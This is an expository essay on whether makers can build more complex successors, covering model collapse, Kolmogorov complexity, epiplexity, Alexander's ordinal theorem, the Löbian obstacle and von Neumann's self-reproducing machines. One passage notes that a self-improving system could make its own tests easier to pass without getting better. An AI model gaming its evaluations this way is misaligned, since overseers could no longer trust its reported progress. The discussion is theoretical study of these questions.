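Hector Zenil and two co-authors discuss what these results mean for language models that train on their own output. The current version of their paper is Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. (Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs, and no computer can carry it out exactly.) Their main argument about closed loops is simpler than the title suggests. A language model is a probability distribution Q over texts. Suppose a successor R learns to predict texts that Q generates.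 Its average penalty is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how unpredictable its texts are, and it doesn't depend on R. D(Q‖R) measures how far R departs from Q. It is never negative and is zero only if R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q. A loop in which each model learns only to imitate the previous one therefore has no tendency to improve.

In practice it gets worse, because each successor learns from only a finite sample. Zenil and colleagues work out the simplest case, with a fixed list of possible outputs. Each generation draws N samples from the last and adopts their frequencies as its own. If diversity is the chance that two random outputs differ, each generation multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/N. With 1,000 samples per generation, expected diversity halves after about 700 generations. Eventually only one output remains,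 and chance determines which one.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar decline in real language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Unlikely but correct material tended to disappear first, and errors built up. Given a prompt about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a tenth of the original articles in each generation's training data, the decline was much smaller.

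Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that nobody has to throw away old data. They compared models trained only on the latest synthetic data with models trained on all the data collected so far, both real and synthetic. They calculated that in linear regression, a simple kind of statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. Experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules had similar results.

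In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that in their mathematical setting even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that researchers were using eight different definitions of collapse, and that the most alarming forecasts assumed conditions unlike those in which companies train models. Zenil and colleagues, writing in 2026, see no contradiction among these results because the results concern different procedures. That seems right. Replacing all the data with synthetic data leads to collapse in theory and in experiments, but it doesn't follow that training on synthetic data generally leads to collapse.

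Zenil and colleagues also correct the claim that a loop needs some fixed minimum share of outside data in every generation. Suppose each new model is a mixture of the last one and the true distribution, and the true distribution's share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The share falls towards zero, but the original error still shrinks to zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. In this model, the error disappears only if the shares add up to infinity.

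### Makers are not closed systems

People who build things add to the information they started with by observing the world. Mahoney wrote in his June 2008 message that human brains can learn 10^9 bits of knowledge, although they develop from only 10^7 bits of genetic information. (He was presumably counting only part of the genome, since the whole genome is hundreds of times larger than that.) If these figures are roughly right, about 99 percent of the information an educated adult could use to design a machine came from the outside world.

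The same is true of most AI systems. A language model's training text is outside information, so the inequality does not limit the K of DeepSeek-V3 to roughly that of its training code. The people who wrote the text had learned from the world and from one another.

Experiments are slower than reading, but people can use them to learn things that nobody knew. A test with two possible results provides at most one bit, so forty such tests can add as much information as a trillion steps of closed computation. These bits are about the world, unlike the model numbers in de Blanc's example. The Venter Institute team used experiments to learn which genes its minimal bacterium needed.

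Zenil and colleagues ran a small experiment that isolates the effect. They used 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. A learner saw the first eight bits of a sequence, then added one more bit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed version, the learner generated each new bit from its current best guess at the rule. In another version, it received the true value at a random position. In a third, it could request the true value at the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most.

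| Source of the 14 extra bits | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own guesses | 54% | 2% |
| True values at random positions | 99% | 88% |
| True values at chosen positions | 100% | 100% |

Guessing at random would give an accuracy of about 50 percent, so the closed learner had learned almost nothing. But its rule agreed with every bit it had accepted, as the other learners' rules did, so it could not tell that it was wrong. The researchers took the hidden rules from a collection of 11,250. Picking out one of them takes about 13.5 bits, and a few well-chosen bits from outside were enough to do this.

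The title's further claim, that self-improvement and the singularity are not near "without symbolic model synthesis", goes well beyond what this toy experiment shows. Zenil and colleagues define symbolic model synthesis to include any system that constructs explicit hypotheses, such as programs or equations, and tests them against something independent. An ordinary neural network that wrote programs, ran them and kept those that worked would qualify. They also describe recent commercial systems as moving in this direction. The definition is so broad that the claim excludes only systems that never check their work against anything outside themselves.

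Zenil and colleagues are more worried about systems whose evaluators must change too. A proof checker stays the same while a model learns to write proofs, but a machine that improved in every field would sometimes have to revise its own tests, and it could make them easier to pass without getting better. Using another model as the judge may not solve this. They measured 26 language models and found, in a result they call exploratory, that models from the same family departed from an ideal predictor in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families (0.29).

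### A strong player with a short description

Outside information isn't always necessary. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games, and became better than any human. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as a puzzle, because AlphaZero's description length seems to imply that it learned next to nothing, which is plainly wrong.

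A rough calculation shows why. AlphaZero's weights depend on the rules of the game, the training code and the random choices made during training, which a computer generates from a single starting number called a seed. Suppose the rules and code take 10,000 lines of 40 characters each, or 400 kilobytes. A typical seed adds 64 bits, and the number of training steps, 700,000, adds about 20. Anyone with this information and enough computing time could reproduce the weights exactly, so under this assumption their K is at most about 400 kilobytes.

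The weight file is more than 200 times the size of the code. The main body of the published network has 38 layers, each with 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 22 million in total. At four bytes each, they take up 90 megabytes. Measured by K, almost all of that is redundant, and AlphaZero is about 2,000 times simpler than the human genome.

The real training run used thousands of chips in parallel, and small differences in timing probably introduced some randomness into the weights. A slower run that did everything in a fixed order would receive nothing from outside, but there is no reason to expect it to produce a weaker player.

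Perfect chess has an even shorter description. A program could follow every possible line of play to its end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. It would fit on a few pages and never make a mistake, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. K doesn't depend on running time, so this program still has a lower K than AlphaZero, which in turn has a lower K than a person who has just learned the rules.

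So someone who measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity (K) can still claim that people make only things simpler than themselves. Neither AlphaZero nor any other program that runs without input is a counterexample. But the claim is then irrelevant to whether machines can surpass people, as AlphaZero did at chess and Go.

AlphaZero's loop improved while Shumailov's decayed. Zenil and colleagues explain the difference by saying that self-play isn't closed in the relevant sense, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed whatever the current network does. For K, though, AlphaZero's loop is completely closed, because the rules are part of the starting program. Both descriptions are accurate. AlphaZero receives no new facts, but it learns from the actual result of each game, even when the network expected a different one. A model that merely imitates its predecessor has no such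 result to check its predictions against.

Self-play works for chess because the rules fully define the game. Mathematics is similar because a proof checker can reject an invalid proof without data from the outside world. But a machine could not learn the melting point of a new alloy from any amount of self-play unless its starting program already contained enough physics and chemistry to calculate it.

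### Structure that a limited observer can learn

If K misses what AlphaZero gained from its training, another measure might capture it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate what is missing with a list of n entries, where one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The list fully determines where the 1 is, but someone who checks the entries one by one doesn't know its position until they find it. With 1,024 entries, the position takes 10 bits to specify. After checking half of them, a searcher has gained an average of 5.5 of those bits. More of the list's information has become available to the searcher, even though the total hasn't changed.

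Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what an observer with limited computing time can learn, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Let X be a source of data. Consider all programs P that can assign a probability to any possible data set within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data once the program is known, and it is small if the program predicts well. For the best program, P*, the length |P*| is the epiplexity of X, and the other term is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure an observer can find in the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

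Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every outcome the same probability. All their bits are entropy. A source that endlessly repeats 01 has very little entropy or epiplexity. Epiplexity is high only if a long program predicts the data so much better than a short one that it saves more bits than its extra length adds.

Unlike K, these quantities can grow greatly under deterministic computation. Finzi and colleagues prove this for the random part. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If it turns 256 bits into a million, K hardly changes, but the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly a million bits. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe. The evidence that computation can also create epiplexity comes from experiments.

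One experiment used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. To compare three of these rules, Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later.

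Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the whole pattern has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Rule 30 produces chaotic patterns. The networks made no progress on it however long they trained, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 produces small structures that travel along the row and interact when they collide. The networks kept improving slowly with more computing time, and epiplexity was much higher.

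The three programs are equally short and perform the same number of steps, so the inequality for K gives the same limit for all of them. But only one produced much that a network could learn, so a limit on total information can't be used to predict which computations will create learnable structure.

Epiplexity also depends on the observer, as another experiment with rule 54 shows. Finzi and colleagues let some networks write out intermediate rows before giving the final one. With enough computing time, these networks did better than the others, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step. The measured epiplexity then fell sharply, since the rule is much shorter than a catalogue of travelling shapes and their collisions. An observer with unlimited time would not need the catalogue. The structure is real and useful for observers like us, but it doesn't violate the inequality.

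The measure has practical weaknesses too. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks, and their two methods often give estimates that differ several-fold. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learns will be useful. The researchers trained networks on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, and the resulting networks were clearly better at judging who was ahead, but networks trained on the two formats did equally well on chess puzzles.

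Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues bears on the common belief that a model trained on human writing can at best match the people who wrote it. They quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that if a model can predict the murderer's name in a mystery just before the detective reveals it, the model must have worked out who did it. The author didn't have to, because an author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. Predicting a text can therefore require reasoning that its writer never did.

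They tested this with sequences made from eight symbols. A simple program chose a random table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. Each network received the table with some of it missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to look up the probabilities it could see and infer the rest from the symbols so far. The networks learned to do both, although the program that produced the data did no inference. The epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was. The experiment can't show how far beyond human authors the same effect could take a model trained on their writing.

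## Whether a mind can build a mind it can vouch for

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander (2019) proved the theorem that comes closest to showing that a mind can't build a better one. It concerns mathematical knowledge rather than description length. If a truthful machine designs another truthful machine without help, and knows both the new machine's code and that it is truthful, then the designer ranks higher on the paper's measure of intelligence. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a simpler version and some ways around the result.

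### Programs that print programs

The scale uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω². Although the ordinals go up forever, any descent through them ends after finitely many steps. The first step down from ω, for example, must land on a whole number. That number can be a billion, or have a billion digits, but only finitely many steps remain from there to zero.

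Alexander wanted to capture a machine's ability to build machines that can themselves build machines. Requiring only that a program print other programs is too weak, because those programs might print nothing. He therefore defined a set of programs by the rule that a program belongs to the set if everything it prints belongs to the set. The rank of each program in the set is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of everything it prints.

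- P0 is the program "End". It prints nothing, so it satisfies the rule automatically, and its rank is 0.
- P1 prints P0 and stops. Its rank is 1.
- P2 prints P1 and stops. Its rank is 2.
- Pω is a short loop that prints P0, P1, P2 and so on forever. Its rank is ω.

A program that prints Pω and stops has rank ω + 1. Alexander takes the smallest set that fits the rule, which excludes a program that only prints copies of itself. If you start with any program in the set and keep moving to a program that the current one prints, you eventually reach one that prints nothing. He calls the members of the set "notations" because each stands for an ordinal.

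Someone could keep writing programs for ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on without ever reaching ω·2. To reach ω·2, they have to notice the pattern and write a loop that continues it, and ω² takes a loop that writes such loops. Alexander argues that each such jump requires pattern recognition, creativity and generalisation, and he measures a machine's intelligence by how far along the ordinals it can get. The score of a truthful machine X, written |X|, is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program X knows to be a notation.

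"Knows" has an idealised meaning here. A machine knows a fact if it would eventually state it, given unlimited time in an empty room to list everything it knows. It also knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

No machine can cover the whole scale, because no program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself, and its rank would then have to be greater than its own rank, which is impossible.

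### Why the maker ranks higher

Suppose X designs Y, knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. The proof that X outranks Y has five steps.

1. If someone asked Y to spend eternity listing the notations it knows, Y would produce some list L. Since Y is a machine, a program could produce the same list.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write that program. Call it P. X doesn't have to run P or simulate Y, because pasting Y's code into a larger program is enough.
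3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything on L is a notation.
4. A program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so X knows that P is one.
5. The rank of P is the smallest ordinal greater than every rank on L, which is exactly Y's score. X's score is greater than the rank of every notation X knows, including P. So |X| > |Y|.

As a toy example, suppose Y knew only P0, P1, P2 and so on. Y's score would be ω. The program X wrote would print the same things as Pω, so its rank would also be ω, and X's score would be at least ω + 1.

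Now suppose X1 makes X2, X2 makes X3, and so on, where each maker works alone, knows the next machine's code and knows that the machine is truthful. The score falls at every step, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the series must end. The theorem doesn't fix the number of generations in advance, because a descent from ω can take a billion steps or more.

Alexander points out that even someone who rejects his measure of intelligence has to accept that there can't be an endless series of machines in which each one knows the code and the truthfulness of the next, because that part of the result doesn't depend on intelligence scores. He compares it to the Knight-Darwin Law, Charles Darwin's principle that no organism fertilises itself forever without occasionally crossing with another individual. In 2019 he took the theorem as a reason to be sceptical about an intelligence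 explosion, though he did not claim to have ruled one out.

### Ways around the theorem

The score covers only mathematical knowledge. Alexander accepts that a machine could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the score. It also does not account for time. Y could be better than X at practical tasks and much faster, perhaps too fast for X to keep up by simulating it. A slow machine with strong axioms can therefore score higher than a fast one that designs better drugs and computers. Alexander says that the descendants' knowledge must still degenerate without outside help, but that they might become more useful for a very long time first.

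The definition of knowledge also favours the maker. If X knows that Y is truthful, X can accept anything Y would ever assert, so X counts as knowing all of it, including results that would take Y a thousand years to reach. X also counts as knowing one more fact, that P is a notation. By the same standard, a laboratory head who could copy a colleague's mind and knew that the colleague never made a mistake would already know everything the colleague was going to discover.

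The theorem applies only to lone makers. Suppose X and another machine, X′, each write half of Y's code and keep their half secret. If they trust each other, both may know that Y is truthful. But neither knows the whole code, so step 2 fails and Y may outrank them both. Alexander notes that a machine would still outrank Y if it had made both X and X′ and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs.

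Choosing at random doesn't help a lone maker. If X picks one of several designs at random and knows that the result will be truthful, X must know that every design it might have picked is truthful, so X outranks all of them.

Y could also learn things after X has built it. Alexander replies that at any moment Y has made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell X what they were. But the theorem then compares Y with a better-informed X, not with the X that built it. X would also have to know that what Y had learned was true. If a mathematics professor told Y that a certain program is a notation, for example, X would have to trust the professor too. So the theorem does not rule out that a machine with access to outside information could overtake its maker.

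The assumption that the maker knows its creation to be truthful fits real AI systems worst. Alexander reasons that a designer who wants a highly intelligent machine will design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods, but a designer can aim at truthfulness without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. Alexander cites the logician Kurt Gödel's 1951 remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". This is close to Lovelace's view of the Analytical Engine, and Turing's reply to her also applies here.

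DeepSeek-V3's parameters are public, but nobody can tell from them which of its answers will be true. Like other language models, it makes false statements, so it isn't a truthful machine in Alexander's sense and has no score. Humans aren't truthful in that sense either, so the theorem doesn't cover human makers.

### Stronger successors without a guarantee

A maker can build its superior without help if it doesn't insist on a guarantee. Let T be a theory whose axioms a program can list and which is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Con(T) is the arithmetic sentence stating that T is consistent, meaning that no proof in T ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel proved in 1931 that if T is consistent, T can't prove Con(T). But a simple program can construct Con(T) from T's axioms and add it to them. The resulting theory, T + Con(T), proves everything that T proves, and also Con(T).

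A machine that reasons with T could build one that reasons with T + Con(T) almost at once. It could not prove that the new machine was consistent, because that would also prove T consistent.

The same recipe can go wrong even when the starting theory is consistent. For example, we can add the false sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is consistent as long as Peano arithmetic is. But it also proves its own inconsistency, since it contains Peano arithmetic. Adding its own consistency sentence therefore creates a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. A machine with that one false belief would build a worthless successor this way, although the method works for a machine whose beliefs are true.

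T + Con(T) proves more than T, but it doesn't necessarily rank higher on Alexander's scale. Let T′ instead be T plus the axiom that every program T proves to be a notation really is one, provided that T can express this axiom. T′ can prove that the program listing all of T's notations is itself a notation, by the reasoning in steps 3 and 4 of Alexander's proof. So T′ outranks T, and if everything T proves is true, everything T′ proves is true as well.

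A machine that reasons with T can write down its successor, T′, without help and with full knowledge of the successor's code. T′ leads to T″ in the same way, and so on indefinitely. This is consistent with Alexander's theorem because none of these machines can prove that its successor is truthful. A lone mind can therefore build a mind that ranks above it, but it can't also know that the new mind is truthful.

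In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing studied how far such a process can go. He started with a theory, added its consistency sentence, then added the consistency sentence of the resulting theory, and so on forever. He combined all these theories into one and continued from there, numbering the stages with ordinals. Getting past an infinite stage requires a program that lists all the earlier theories, much as Pω lists P0, P1 and P2. Many programs can do this, and it matters which one is used.

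Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. Nobody has proved it, but a computer can check it for any particular number. Turing showed that if a statement of this type is true, then some choice of program leads to a theory that proves it by stage ω + 1. This is not a practical method of proof, because the right program has the statement built into it, and recognising that program is as hard as knowing that the statement is true.

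Later writers credit the logician John Myhill with applying the idea to machines that build machines. His essay *The abstract theory of self-reproduction* (1964, also in *Essays on Cellular Automata*, 1970) is the usual reference for machines whose offspring can prove more than their parents in every generation. Such a machine needs only two instructions, one to print the theorems of its theory T and one to build a machine of the same type with T + Con(T) in place of T. The historical chapter *From Idea to Reality* recounts how von Neumann had earlier shown that self-copying machines could have offspring capable of more complex tasks. The descriptions of Myhill's machines barely grow, as in Mahoney's series of self-improving programs, so their growing strength is compatible with the limits on K.

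### The Löbian obstacle

A cautious machine might build a successor only if it could prove the successor was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). In the simplest case, an agent acts only when it can prove, using a theory T, that the action is safe. Ideally, it could build a successor that follows the same rule, which could then build another, repeating like tiles on a floor.

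Before it builds the successor, the agent has to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. Since the successor also reasons with T, the agent has to use T to prove that T's proofs are reliable. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is almost never possible, because T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T already proves S. For example, a consistent T can't prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

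So the agent can't give its successor general permission to act on its proofs. It would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe, which defeats much of the purpose of building it. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, if T is strong enough to prove those axioms reliable. But that successor could approve only one with still weaker axioms, and the series would decline much as it does in Alexander's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

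The obstacle depends on the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation and sketches results on when agents that choose the option with the best expected outcome will keep their properties as they modify themselves.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

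*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives a related limit for systems that must verify a proposed change before they adopt it. The limit does not apply to a system that considers only finitely many proposals and spends a bounded amount of time on each. A machine could, for example, test a thousand modified versions of itself for an hour each and keep the best one. The tests would not prove anything about how that version would behave afterwards, but the machine might still improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that such obstacles limit recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence".

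People already build things on evidence that falls short of proof. Sometimes they don't need to trust a machine because they can check its answers. If a machine produces possible factors of a 500-digit number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to see if they are right. Where no such check exists, small risks add up as machines design their successors. If each new machine had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious unnoticed flaw, the chance that a hundred generations would all be sound is about 37 percent. That is a good reason to worry about where a long series of self-designed machines would lead, but it does not show that the machines would stop becoming more capable.

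### Gödel's theorem and human minds

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. Suppose a machine reasoning with some theory T could prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician could. If T is consistent, the machine can't prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. But the mathematician, they argue, can see that Con(T) is true, so the machine doesn't match the mathematician. If this argument is right, it applies to any machine, so no machine could match or surpass people in mathematics.

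The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that the mathematician may not be able to see that Con(T) is true. Gödel proved that *if* T is consistent, then T can't prove Con(T), and a machine that reasons with T can prove that too. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that T is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but the T in this argument has to capture everything a human mathematician could ever prove. It might be so complicated that nobody could tell it was consistent by looking at it. It might not even be consistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. Turing had answered an earlier form of the objection in 1950 by pointing out that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be justified in feeling superior when a machine does.

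In 1985 the logician William Reinhardt proved that an idealised machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Timothy Carlson showed in 2000 that a machine can consistently know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, without knowing which. In *A machine that knows its own code* (2013), Alexander constructed a machine that knows its code but not its truthfulness. If people were machines of either kind, they could still find Lucas and Penrose's argument convincing.

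Reinhardt's result also explains why a machine can print a copy of itself without contradicting Alexander's theorem. The machine knows the copy's code, but it can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know the same about itself.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, his side of a planned debate with the logician Selmer Bringsjord, Rapaport argues more generally that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is beyond computation. He adds that no such argument is generally accepted in the way that the proof about the halting problem is.

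### Bringsjord's argument from classes of machines

Bringsjord, who directs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, called the singularity a mathematical impossibility in the Mind Matters News podcast *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022). He has also argued, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), that belief in it is a matter of faith.

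Bringsjord's argument relies on a hierarchy from computability theory, which classifies machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers are in the same class as Turing machines, and none of them can solve the halting problem. Mathematicians can define more powerful machines that would solve it, but an ordinary computer can't create one by computation, because it could then solve the halting problem by using the new machine's answers. Bringsjord concludes that machines designing other machines can never move up a class and can only gain speed. He doesn't count speed as intelligence, arguing that nobody admires Aristotle for working quickly.

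The theorem is correct, but Bringsjord's conclusion doesn't follow from it. David Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that intelligence, in the ordinary sense, isn't a matter of computational class. If human brains are in the same class as ordinary computers, so are the brains of mice and apes, and so was Einstein's. They differ enormously in intelligence, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think people are near the top of the class.

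Machines in the same class can also differ in ways other than speed. In the same podcast, Bringsjord criticises people who base their predictions on faster hardware, and says the hard part is finding the right processes to run on it. A machine that found better processes would improve without changing its class.

Bringsjord also holds that people are above the class of ordinary computers. One of his reasons is that mathematicians reason about infinite objects, whereas an algorithm must be finite. But Pω is a finite program with an infinite rank, and a mathematician's proof about infinite sets is a finite text that a computer can check.

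Chalmers adds that if people are above that class, they probably owe it to natural processes that no computer can reproduce. Engineers might then be able to use the same processes in a machine. Even an ordinary computer might be able to build such a machine, if it could observe the processes and direct the assembly. The theorem covers only what a computer can do with its internal resources and digital inputs, not what it can build out of physical materials.

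## Von Neumann's threshold, above which machines can make more complex machines

Von Neumann studied machines that pick up physical parts and assemble them into other machines. In the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he argued that a machine above a certain size can build machines more complex than itself. He never edited the lectures. After his death, his colleague Arthur Burks reconstructed them for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* from listeners' notes and the typescript of a bad recording, so some of the wording is Burks's.

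### Two opposite convictions

Von Neumann began with two contradictory statements, each of which seems obvious in the right frame of mind. One, suggested by machine tools, is that a maker is more complicated than what it makes, because it must hold a description of the product as well as the means to build it. This is the containment argument applied to machines. On this view, complication is "degenerative", meaning that it decreases from maker to product.

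Living things suggest the opposite, since they produce others like themselves and today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones. Von Neumann found it inconceivable that the early organisms contained any description of the later ones. He granted that a human gene might need to carry only a few cues, because it acts inside a human body that already exists. But the earliest organisms had only lifeless matter around them, so the same explanation doesn't work for evolution.

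Von Neumann studied the question using theoretical machines, whose parts and rules he could define completely, because nobody understood organisms well enough to settle it with biology.

### How a machine can build a more complex one

In June 1948 von Neumann described eight kinds of machine parts to a small group of friends. Four handle signals. One sends a signal if either of its inputs is active, another only if both are, and another only if one is active and the other is not. The fourth produces signals of its own. The remaining parts are rigid girders, an organ that welds parts together, an organ that cuts them apart, and a muscle that contracts. The machine floats among an unlimited supply of these parts and identifies them by touch. It can recognize a girder, for example, because a girder doesn't transmit a signal. Von Neumann ignored fuel and energy at this stage.

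A long chain of girders serves as a tape. At each joint, an extra girder sticking out to the side stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0. Any machine X has a tape, written φ(X), that gives the steps for building it. Three machines work with such tapes:

- A, the constructor, follows any tape φ(X) and builds X, using up the tape as it goes.
- B, the copier, turns any tape into two identical tapes.
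- C, the controller, switches A and B on at the right times, ties the finished machine to a tape, and cuts both loose.

Von Neumann remarked that A and B on their own don't challenge the idea that complication degenerates. A can build X only from a description as complex as X, while B only copies tapes, and two copies of a tape are no more advanced than one. The combination A + B + C behaves differently when it carries the tape φ(A + B + C).

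1. C has B turn the tape into two tapes.
2. C has A follow one of them, which produces a new A + B + C.
3. C ties the other tape to the new machine and releases them.

The new machine and its tape are identical to the original parent and its tape. The parent has lost its tape, so it can't reproduce again, but Burks points out that it could keep one if B made three copies. In a manuscript that von Neumann began in 1952, the machine builds first and copies afterwards, with the same result.

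The machine uses the tape in two ways, which Binghamton University's lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* call translating and copying. A translates the tape by following its marks as instructions, and B copies the marks without interpreting them. If the machine only translated the tape, its offspring would have no tape and could not reproduce.

The tape has to be copied because it cannot describe the whole machine, including itself. The later manuscript shows this for machines that are patterns of cells on a grid. A machine that fits in a square of 100 by 100 cells has at most 10,000 cells, but its description in von Neumann's notation takes up at least 20,012. The machine has no room for its own description, and a tape that also described itself would have to be longer still. With a copier, the tape only has to describe A, B and C. B can duplicate a tape of any length without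 growing, and von Neumann identified this as the essential step.

He also explained why B should copy a description and not the machine itself. B has to probe every part of whatever it copies, and probing a working machine could set it off and change it during the copying, while a tape stays unchanged. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, translating it into proteins and copying it before they divide. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, more than three years after the lecture.

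Now suppose A + B + C is given the tape φ(A + B + C + F), where F is any other machine. The same steps produce A + B + C + F, with a copy of that tape. If F adds numbers, the offspring can add numbers, although its parent couldn't, and it will pass this ability on to its own offspring. The parent's and offspring's tapes are equally long, so if A + B + C has a million parts and F has a thousand, the offspring has a thousand more parts than its parent. (Von Neumann called the extra machine D in the lecture and F in the manuscript.)

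### What the construction proves

The construction refutes the containment argument as a general principle, because the product can have the same machinery as its maker, a copy of the same description, and F as well. A, B and C don't need to grow when F does, so a constructor of fixed size can build machines of any size if its tape is long enough. An argument for a complexity ceiling on what humans can build therefore needs a reason that applies to people in particular.

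But the parent doesn't invent F. Someone or something had to put F's full description on the parent's tape. The offspring has more parts, and more complication if F can do something difficult, but its Kolmogorov complexity hardly differs from the parent's because the tape already described F. The gain also happens only once, since A + B + C + F makes exact copies of itself. Any further growth requires a different tape.

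Von Neumann considered how random changes to the tape would affect the offspring. If a change affects the description of A, B or C, the offspring will usually be sterile. If it affects the description of F, the offspring has a modified machine, F′, and passes F′ on. He expected most random changes to be lethal. On a tape with a million binary marks, reversing one mark at random adds at most 20 bits of information, enough to identify which mark changed. These bits come from chance, so they have no tendency to be useful. Selection could keep the few changes that help, as it does in evolution, but the 1949 construction has no test to tell better machines from worse ones.

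Von Neumann had no measure of complication, so he could not prove that it grows. His later manuscript lists five questions about machines that build machines. He expected to show that a machine can build any other machine of its general kind, and that it can reproduce. The last question was whether such machines can progress from simpler to more complicated types and from less to more efficient ones. He thought he could answer it only in part, because nobody had defined efficiency precisely.

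In the lecture, von Neumann said that above the threshold, synthesis can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He added the condition "if properly arranged", but did not specify in his construction what arrangement would keep the growth going. He therefore left open the possibility of an explosion but did not prove that one would occur.

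In the previous lecture, von Neumann had suggested that engineers might be close to the limit of how complicated a machine they could build without a much deeper theory of information, but he warned that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

### Copying is the easier problem

Burks chose the book's title. Von Neumann had called his outline for the lectures "Theory and Organization of Complicated Automata". Many later readers took self-copying to be the main achievement, and some thought it trivial. Von Neumann acknowledged that growing crystals reproduce themselves by any naive definition. In 1984 Christopher Langton published a loop of 86 cells that copies itself on a grid, and in 1989 John Byl reduced the number to 12.

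Barry McMullin, who studies artificial life at Dublin City University, argued in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that von Neumann's main problem was to explain how machines could give rise to more complex machines, and that self-copying was part of the answer, not the problem itself. The order of the lecture supports this reading, since von Neumann set out the puzzle about complication before he described any machine that copies itself.

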